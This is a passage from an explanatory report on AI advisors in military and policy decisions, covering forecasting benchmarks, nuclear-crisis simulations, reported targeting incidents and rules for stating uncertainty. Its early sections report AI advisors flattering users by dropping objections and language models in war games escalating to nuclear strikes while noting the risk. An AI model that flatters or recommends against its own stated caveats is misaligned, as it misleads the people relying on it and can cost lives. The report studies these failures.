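An advisor may also move its answer closer to what the user already thinks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces this to human feedback too, since raters prefer responses that agree with them and training rewards those responses.

Flattery does the most harm to a user who wants a second opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions and his AI advisor on 80 percent, and that their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 86 percent of the time, so agreement is a good reason for confidence. If the commander gives his view first and the advisor drops half of its objections, they agree more often, but they are right only 69 percent of the time when they do. If the advisor drops every objection, that figure falls to 60 percent, the same as the commander's accuracy without an advisor.

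If an AI advisor gives a flattering answer as confidently as any other, its stated confidence won't show that the answer is flattery. Human staffs can also tell their superiors what they want to hear. The analysts in Saigon who knew that headquarters would reject a higher count of the enemy produced a lower one. An AI advisor has no career to protect, but it can pick up the user's opinion from a single phrase in the question, even when the user hasn't asked for agreement.

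### Forecasting against experts

Forecasts of real events are a harder test than quiz questions, because nobody knows the answers yet. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest standing, published on 1 December. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

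| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals are still ahead, but their latest lead is far too small to be statistically significant. The published significance test implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be better. Professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an organisation that chooses an AI forecaster without checking its record should not expect it to do as well as the ten best bots.

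ForecastBench, a rival test, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

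Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute itself says its statistical adjustment for the passage of time is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these objections are fair. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence because it uses fresh human forecasts, and it now also shows a very small gap.

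Good Judgment also asks whether the systems are forecasting or copying. On market questions, ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that no entrant, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price it was given, so the market questions may be a poor test of anyone's independent judgement. Copying a good market price is sensible, but a government considering a secret operation has no market to copy.

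Even an accurate probability may not be much help with a decision. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that the harder problem now is using the forecasts, because a decision maker also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change the odds. He thinks AI could help with this, since it can examine many alternatives quickly and cheaply.

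### Language models in simulated crises

Crises involve an opponent who reacts, unlike most forecasting questions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and their own abilities, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

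| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deliberate all-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because a random accident in the simulation made its chosen action more extreme.

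GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all. It used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, and won most of those games. Its opponents failed to predict this change. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out and predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have expected a cautious advisor.

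The models' comments on their own limits did not make them more careful. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. An advisor can therefore give a sound caveat and still recommend something that ignores it.

The games had features that encouraged escalation. Payne's instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may partly explain the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. The win rates are also rough because each model played so few games.

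*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger but simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, recommended an action from a fixed list. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

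In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Payne's figure of 95 percent is higher partly because it counts whole games, which averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The deadlines, the opponent and the aim of winning in his games may explain much of the remaining difference, though the two tests also used partly different models.

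For a prospective user, the benchmark's more useful finding is that the advice often changed between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A leader who asked only once would not have known whether the model would give the same answer again. Consistency did not make a model safe, though, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

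The models' advice also depended on the details of the question. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. The effect of language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave several models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The difference is concerning, although the strike rates themselves can't be applied to a real crisis because the scenario made a nuclear launch the winning move and ruled out retaliation.

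Simulations like these can show that an advisor's recommendation depends on a deadline, the language used or chance. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government, because the rate varies widely with the simulation's design. Fixed lists of options can also exclude the best advice. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so 14 times on arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, an option missing from the original list.

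Neither study included a person receiving the advice. Payne's models played leaders, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might accept it because it was well written and came from a system with a good forecasting record. Payne argues that simulated play could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people. That will be difficult for nuclear war, because no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

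## Reports from AI decision aids in use

Simulated crises usually leave out the person who receives the advice. Since 2024, reporters have described several real operations in which soldiers or analysts acted on the output of AI systems. Most of these accounts rely on anonymous officials, and the armed forces involved have released little to confirm or refute them.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

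In spring 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation published that September, the report was false and an analyst had used AI to produce it.

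According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), CNN's four sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report just before the operation and found the mistake. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but this is an opinion about what China would have done. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

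Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports, citing CNN, that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

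The claim about nuclear parts was an inference, and the report's readers needed to know how it had been reached. It is unclear from CNN's account whether the chatbot's output included any warning of uncertainty. The analyst should have added a warning if there was none, and if there was one, it was left out when the analyst or the AI wrote the report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Its readers, like those of the British dossier on Iraq's weapons, could not tell how much to doubt it.

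Even an accurate chatbot would often be wrong when it reports that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, because so few ships carry them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ship in 10,000 carries them, and that a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 ships, it would flag the one carrying nuclear parts and about ten others, so a flagged ship has only about a 9 percent chance of carrying them. The chance is higher if the analyst already had a good reason to suspect the ship, but a commander can't take that into account unless the report gives the reason.

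Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, but it fits the commanders less well because they may not have known that a machine was involved. They trusted a type of document they had learned to trust when people wrote it. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report was labelled as written with AI.

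Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who co-wrote the study of the SIGMA war games, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. In this case, writing the report by hand might have made the analyst notice how little evidence there was.

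Human checking caught the error, but only after aircraft had taken off. Schuler, citing CNN, adds that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output, so another unit might not have checked at all.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

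President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran. But the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Suspicion soon fell on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the US company Palantir. According to Defense One (2026), Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing public information with sources such as military intelligence databases, matches weapons to the targets, and assesses the damage afterwards. It also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents. Because Maven draws on these databases, an error in one of them can pass into its suggestions even if the software works as designed.

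The military apparently missed a chance to correct such an error. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

The New York Times reported that the satellite imagery was seven years old, but its age may be only part of the explanation. If Amnesty's dates are right, an image from 2019 should already have shown the wall, so a reviewer could have seen that the school was separate from the base. Newer imagery would have helped only if someone had checked it for changes.

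A Bloomberg investigation in September gives the most detailed account of the causes, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials described preventable failures that included over-reliance on Maven, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). They also cited flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists all four causes, although its headline names only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

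Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues against blaming AI, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that US Central Command had compiled over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers, and that people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If those people had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

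Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. This is plausible, but it concerns an AI check that apparently nobody ran, so it does not contradict Bloomberg's sources, who were describing how people used the system they had. Maven could have contributed to the strike without choosing the school if its speed led reviewers to spend less time on each target, making them more likely to miss an old error.

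Reports also disagree about Claude's role. The Decoder says the model, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. A language model could have repeated an error when summarising documents about the base without proposing the strike.

| Claim about Minab | Evidence |
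| --- | --- |
| Missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people | Consistent reports from many sources, though the exact toll varies |
| The missiles were American | US officials speaking to reporters; Trump blamed Iran |
| The target data were out of date | Several news organisations, partly from unnamed officials |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the review, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
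| A chatbot selected the school | Conflicting press reports and no public record of the decision |

The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for the results. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

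Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir has since upgraded the Maven targeting system to re-review the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. This should catch contradictions between sources that the system can read. It would not have caught the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had also connected the tool that held it. If every connected source repeats the same outdated entry, a second review will find no contradiction.

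Critics of Maven also cite its accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and they measure how well Maven recognises unknown objects. Nobody needed to do that at Minab, because the building was already on a list under the wrong description.

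### Somalia before and after Maven

A comparison of many strikes might show more about Maven's effect than the Minab strike alone. Shabibi (2026) attempted such a comparison in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an air base in Somalia in December 2017, a date taken from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. US forces had by then been fighting the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia for a decade. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

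| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, accounting for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but chance alone would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in five.

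Maven may have made it easier to carry out more strikes, but a change of policy also made it easier. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules covered only the last nine months of the "before" period but all of the "after" period, so deaths per strike could have risen even without Maven.

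The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since the campaign began in 2007, while the US military acknowledges five. Airwars includes strikes that the United States has not admitted to, because the United States has passed off some covert strikes as other forces' work. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that this approach can also wrongly count other countries' strikes as American.

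A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it. The Intercept, which co-published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), concedes that other factors contributed. The headline is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it to mean that Maven caused the rise. The analysis supports the narrower conclusion that the Somalia record contains no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm.

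Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, as US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

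If the survivor's account is true, the software still did its task correctly by detecting a vehicle, but it had not established who was inside. Detection by a machine may have made the vehicle look more suspicious than it was, although Shabibi's account does not include the commander's reasons.

### Approving targets in Gaza

The best-known earlier reports concern Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in the first months of the Gaza war. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked people as suspected Hamas members and that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. Keating recounts that they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 percent of the time.

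The army disputed this account of what the software did and how carefully people checked it. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the army said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The second disagreement matters more for civilians. A list of 1,000 names with a 10 percent error rate includes 100 people who should not be on it. If officers approve every name, all 100 remain at risk regardless of what the software is called, but investigating each name might remove most of them. Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that officers reject wrong targets. An army could measure this by inserting known errors into a training exercise and counting how many its officers catch.

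In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who has only a few minutes and sees only what the system displays can approve a target without being able to tell whether it is right.

### Counting targets

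Maven's supporters point to its speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. Feldstein objects in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that such systems measure the pace of attacks and the number of targets, not strategic success.

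A count of strikes, like the body count in Vietnam, measures activity more directly than progress. Destroying a thousand buildings might bring a government to negotiate or make it more determined to fight, and the count would be the same either way. Finding targets quickly can still save lives, since a mobile missile launcher may be gone within an hour. But no targeting system can establish that a campaign is working, and it would be a mistake to treat the number of strikes as evidence that it is.

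A faster pace also leads to more mistakes unless accuracy improves with it. Suppose one entry in 500 on a target list is wrong. A military that strikes 100 targets per campaign will, on average, hit one wrong target every five campaigns. If it strikes 1,000 per campaign, it will average two wrong targets in each. To keep the number of mistakes at its old level, it would need a list with only one wrong entry in 5,000.

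Checking more targets also takes more time. At two hours each, 100 targets take 200 hours of work and 1,000 take 2,000. A commander who speeds up the strikes and cuts the number of reviewers has in effect decided to check each target less thoroughly or to leave more of the checking to software. The reported staffing cuts before Minab therefore matter to the argument about AI.

People made similar mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that the databases used to check the target did not have the embassy's correct location. No AI was involved, so strikes like the one at Minab could have happened without Maven.

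This is a good reason to fix the databases, whatever happens to the software, but it does not show that AI made no difference at Minab. That depends on how often such errors go uncaught with and without AI. Albergotti himself compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can be safer than human drivers overall and still cause terrible accidents. Researchers can compare crashes per mile for cars, but nobody has published equivalent figures for targeting.

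### Why incidents do not give an error rate

Collections of incidents are a doubtful source for those figures. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Minab as *Incident 1492* and describes Maven as "reportedly" implicated. A similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has at least two entries that include the school strike, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) and *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026). Both carry AI-generated summaries of news coverage. The first says Maven "played a central role" in accelerating decisions and choosing targets, which is more definite than the evidence allows.

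Someone who counted entries would therefore count the same strike more than once. Removing the duplicates would not solve the main problem, because the number of incidents that become public depends on three quantities:

public incidents = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that become public

Suppose one army uses a system 1,000 times and it is wrong 10 percent of the time, while another army uses a different system 100,000 times and it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Each system makes 100 errors. If one error in 100 becomes public, each system produces one news story, although the first system's error rate is 100 times higher.

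The share of errors that become public is unknown and varies with the kind of error. A missile that destroys a school attracts reporters and satellite analysts. The ship's story came out because four people talked to CNN. If a strike hits the wrong truck in a remote area, the military may record the dead as fighters, and nobody may connect the mistake to software. A false intelligence report that leads to no action may stay in the files.

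Successes are even less visible. If Maven flagged that a building had become a clinic and an officer took the building off the target list, there would be no strike to investigate. Maven's makers may publicise some successes, but they have a reason to choose the most impressive ones.

After the CNN and Bloomberg reports, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate both incidents and determine whether the military had failed to disclose others, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The investigations could uncover more errors, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times the tools were used.

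The inspectors could estimate the error rate by choosing past recommendations at random, including those that officers rejected, and checking each against the best evidence now available. If they checked 300 and found no errors, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. They would still miss mistakes that left no evidence, such as the misidentification of a man whom nobody reported missing.

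## How an AI advisor should state what its model leaves out

The report about the Chinese ship's cargo reached US commanders in a familiar format that did not show how weak its central claim was. Intelligence agencies and bank supervisors have spent decades writing rules to prevent this, and an AI advisor could follow many of them with little change. Researchers have tested only a few of these rules, so the others rest on custom or argument.

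### Numbers beside words

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts the episode and proposes fixed ranges for a few standard phrases. "Almost certain", for example, would mean 93 percent, give or take about six points.

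Kent also wanted readers to be able to tell facts from judgements. In his example, an officer describing aerial photographs reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which anyone can see in the pictures. The officer adds that it is almost certainly a military airfield, which is a judgement, and that its owners may turn it into a strategic base, which is speculation about their plans. A language model can write all three statements in the same assured tone.

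According to the CIA's later note on Kent's essay, his attempt to quantify judgements did not prevail. People still disagree about what words for probability mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from the CIA's archives, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. In a large public quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" means a higher probability.

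US intelligence agencies now have an official scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015).

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
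| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Readers don't learn what probability terms mean just because an official scale defines them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements that used the directive's terms. Without any numbers, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. With the range in brackets after each term, they matched 66 percent of the time. Letting readers open a table of the ranges or hover over a term to see its range made little difference. People reading sentences from UN climate reports also came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were in the sentence than when they were in a separate table.

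An AI advisor should state the probability as a number in the sentence itself. This helps even readers who know by heart what range of probabilities each word stands for. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only above a probability of 40 percent. "Unlikely" could mean 30 percent, in which case the reader should not take it, or 44 percent, in which case they should.

Describing a probability in words can also imply a recommendation. "There is a chance of an attack" suggests taking precautions and "an attack is doubtful" suggests that they are unnecessary, though a speaker might use either phrase for a probability of 30 percent. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation.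 An advisor can give the likelihood as a number and state its recommendation separately.

### Likelihood and confidence

Two estimates of 50 percent can be based on very different amounts of evidence. Someone might give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads because it has done so in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and give a drawing pin a 50 percent chance of landing point up because they have never dropped one. Three heads in a row would barely change the estimate for the coin, but three point-up landings in a row should raise the estimate for the pin to 80 percent, assuming that every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start.

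In ICD 203's terms, the likelihood is the same in both cases, but confidence is high for the coin and low for the pin. A decision maker who can wait needs to know the confidence as well as the likelihood, because a little more evidence could change a low-confidence estimate a great deal.

The directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only the words "high" and "attack". Analysts must also explain the basis for their confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used the language of confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

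ICD 203 already requires intelligence analysts to disclose most of what an AI advisor should. They must describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information, and state any assumption their argument depends on and what follows if it is wrong. They must also assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement.

However, the agencies' adoption of these rules does not show that the rules improve decisions. The directive gives every likelihood term a range but does not define high or low confidence, so two agencies could use the same label for different amounts of evidence. It is also hard to check whether analysts comply. ODNI has a scale for grading reports against the standards, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale is reliable or valid.

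### What bank supervisors asked for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk of relying on models. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), traces this risk to models with errors and to sound models that people misuse or misunderstand. It says that if a bank lacks the data to test a model properly, its senior managers should be "fully informed" of the model's limitations when they use it. It also describes testing as an important check in calm periods, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

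The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance recommends reports that show a range of estimates under different inputs and assumptions, partly to avoid "spurious precision". Its main principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. It warns that a model's users are poor critics because they seldom question a result that benefits them.

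Within a year, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office switched to a model that halved its measured risk. This shows that a bank could have the right instructions and still do the opposite, though one case can't show that the guidance had no effect at other banks.

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with a shorter one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and still advises users to understand and communicate a model's limitations. But it cuts the section on using models to a single paragraph and drops the advice to show decision makers a range and the warning about self-interested users. It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

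The new guidance covers conventional AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions. If a language model summarises a bank's value-at-risk figures for the board, the guidance covers the calculation but not the summary, where a caveat could easily be lost. The older text was not much better suited to language models, because it defined a model as something with quantitative output.

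In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. The agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following an executive order.

The OCC's framework ties controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. The OCC notes that a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is not designed to do and when a person should review its output. It may also monitor rare, harmful errors in addition to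 average performance. The framework creates no requirements, but a bank that wants its AI advisor to disclose what its model leaves out can draw on these suggestions.

### Probabilities inside a model

A worked example shows what such a disclosure might contain. Suppose a ministry must decide whether to move fuel from a depot that an armed group may attack within the next 30 days. Moving it would cost $4 million and avert a loss of $10 million if the group attacks. If *p* is the probability of an attack, leaving the fuel has an expected cost of $10*p* million, so moving it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.4.

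An analyst runs a computer model of the armed group 1,000 times, and an attack occurs in 520 of the runs. It is tempting to tell the minister that the probability is 52 percent. Thompson and Smith argue that a figure like this describes the model. It becomes a probability about the world only when someone judges how well the model represents the world. The full calculation would be

P(attack) = P(model adequate) × P(attack if adequate) + P(model inadequate) × P(attack if inadequate)

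The model's runs give only one of these quantities, the 52 percent probability of an attack if the model is adequate. Reporting that figure unadjusted treats the model as certain to be adequate. Suppose experts think there is a 70 percent chance that the model is adequate, and a 10 percent chance of an attack if it is not. The probability of an attack is then 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 39 percent, and the fuel should stay where it is.

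Running the model more times will not correct for what it leaves out. One reason is the Hawkmoth Effect, Thompson and Smith's name for the way a tiny error in a model's equations, shared by every run, can grow into a large error in the forecast. In the better-known Butterfly Effect, the tiny error is in the starting conditions of a chaotic system such as the weather, and forecasters can allow for it by running the model from many slightly different starting points. The Hawkmoth argument is strongest for chaotic systems and long forecasts, and Thompson and Smith accept that an imperfect model may give useful forecasts for quite a long time.

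Many central banks used models of the economy that had no financial sector. Modellers knew about the omission, but it may well have made a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 impossible in the models. People who used the models' forecasts needed to know this more than they needed a better estimate of next year's growth.

The correction comes from expert judgement, which has a mixed record. The credit rating agency made its model's results worse by adjusting them, and most of Tetlock's political experts forecast poorly. An advisor that lowers 52 percent to 39 percent should therefore report both figures and the reason for the change, so that the reader can reject the adjustment and still use the original estimate.

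### Choices that hold up under several models

Robust decision making, developed at RAND, reduces the need to agree on a single probability. Analysts begin with the options and test each one under many models or sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which an option does badly, then change the option or add a new one to reduce the damage. They seek a choice that does acceptably well across the whole range, even if not the best under any one model. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan supplies decades ahead.

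Suppose the ministry has three models of the armed group, which put the probability of an attack at 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70. It could also spend $2 million to move only the 60 percent of the fuel that is easiest to reach, leaving $4 million worth at risk. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars. "Regret" is how much more an option costs than the best option under the same model.

| Option | Cost if *p* = 0.30 | Cost if *p* = 0.55 | Cost if *p* = 0.70 | Largest regret |
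| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the fuel | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Move all of it | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Move 60 percent | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Moving 60 percent of the fuel costs at most $0.8 million more than the cheapest choice under any of the models, though it is never the cheapest itself. An analyst who averaged the three probabilities to get 0.52 would have found that moving everything was slightly cheaper, at $4.0 million against about $4.1 million, and might never have mentioned the 60 percent option.

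Choosing the option with the smallest regret ignores how plausible each model is, so one absurd model can determine the choice. If three models omit the same factor, an option that does well in all of them can still fail. Thompson and Smith similarly object that a collection of imperfect models is not a random sample of possible futures, so the average of the models may not be close to the real probability.

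### Two versions of a brief

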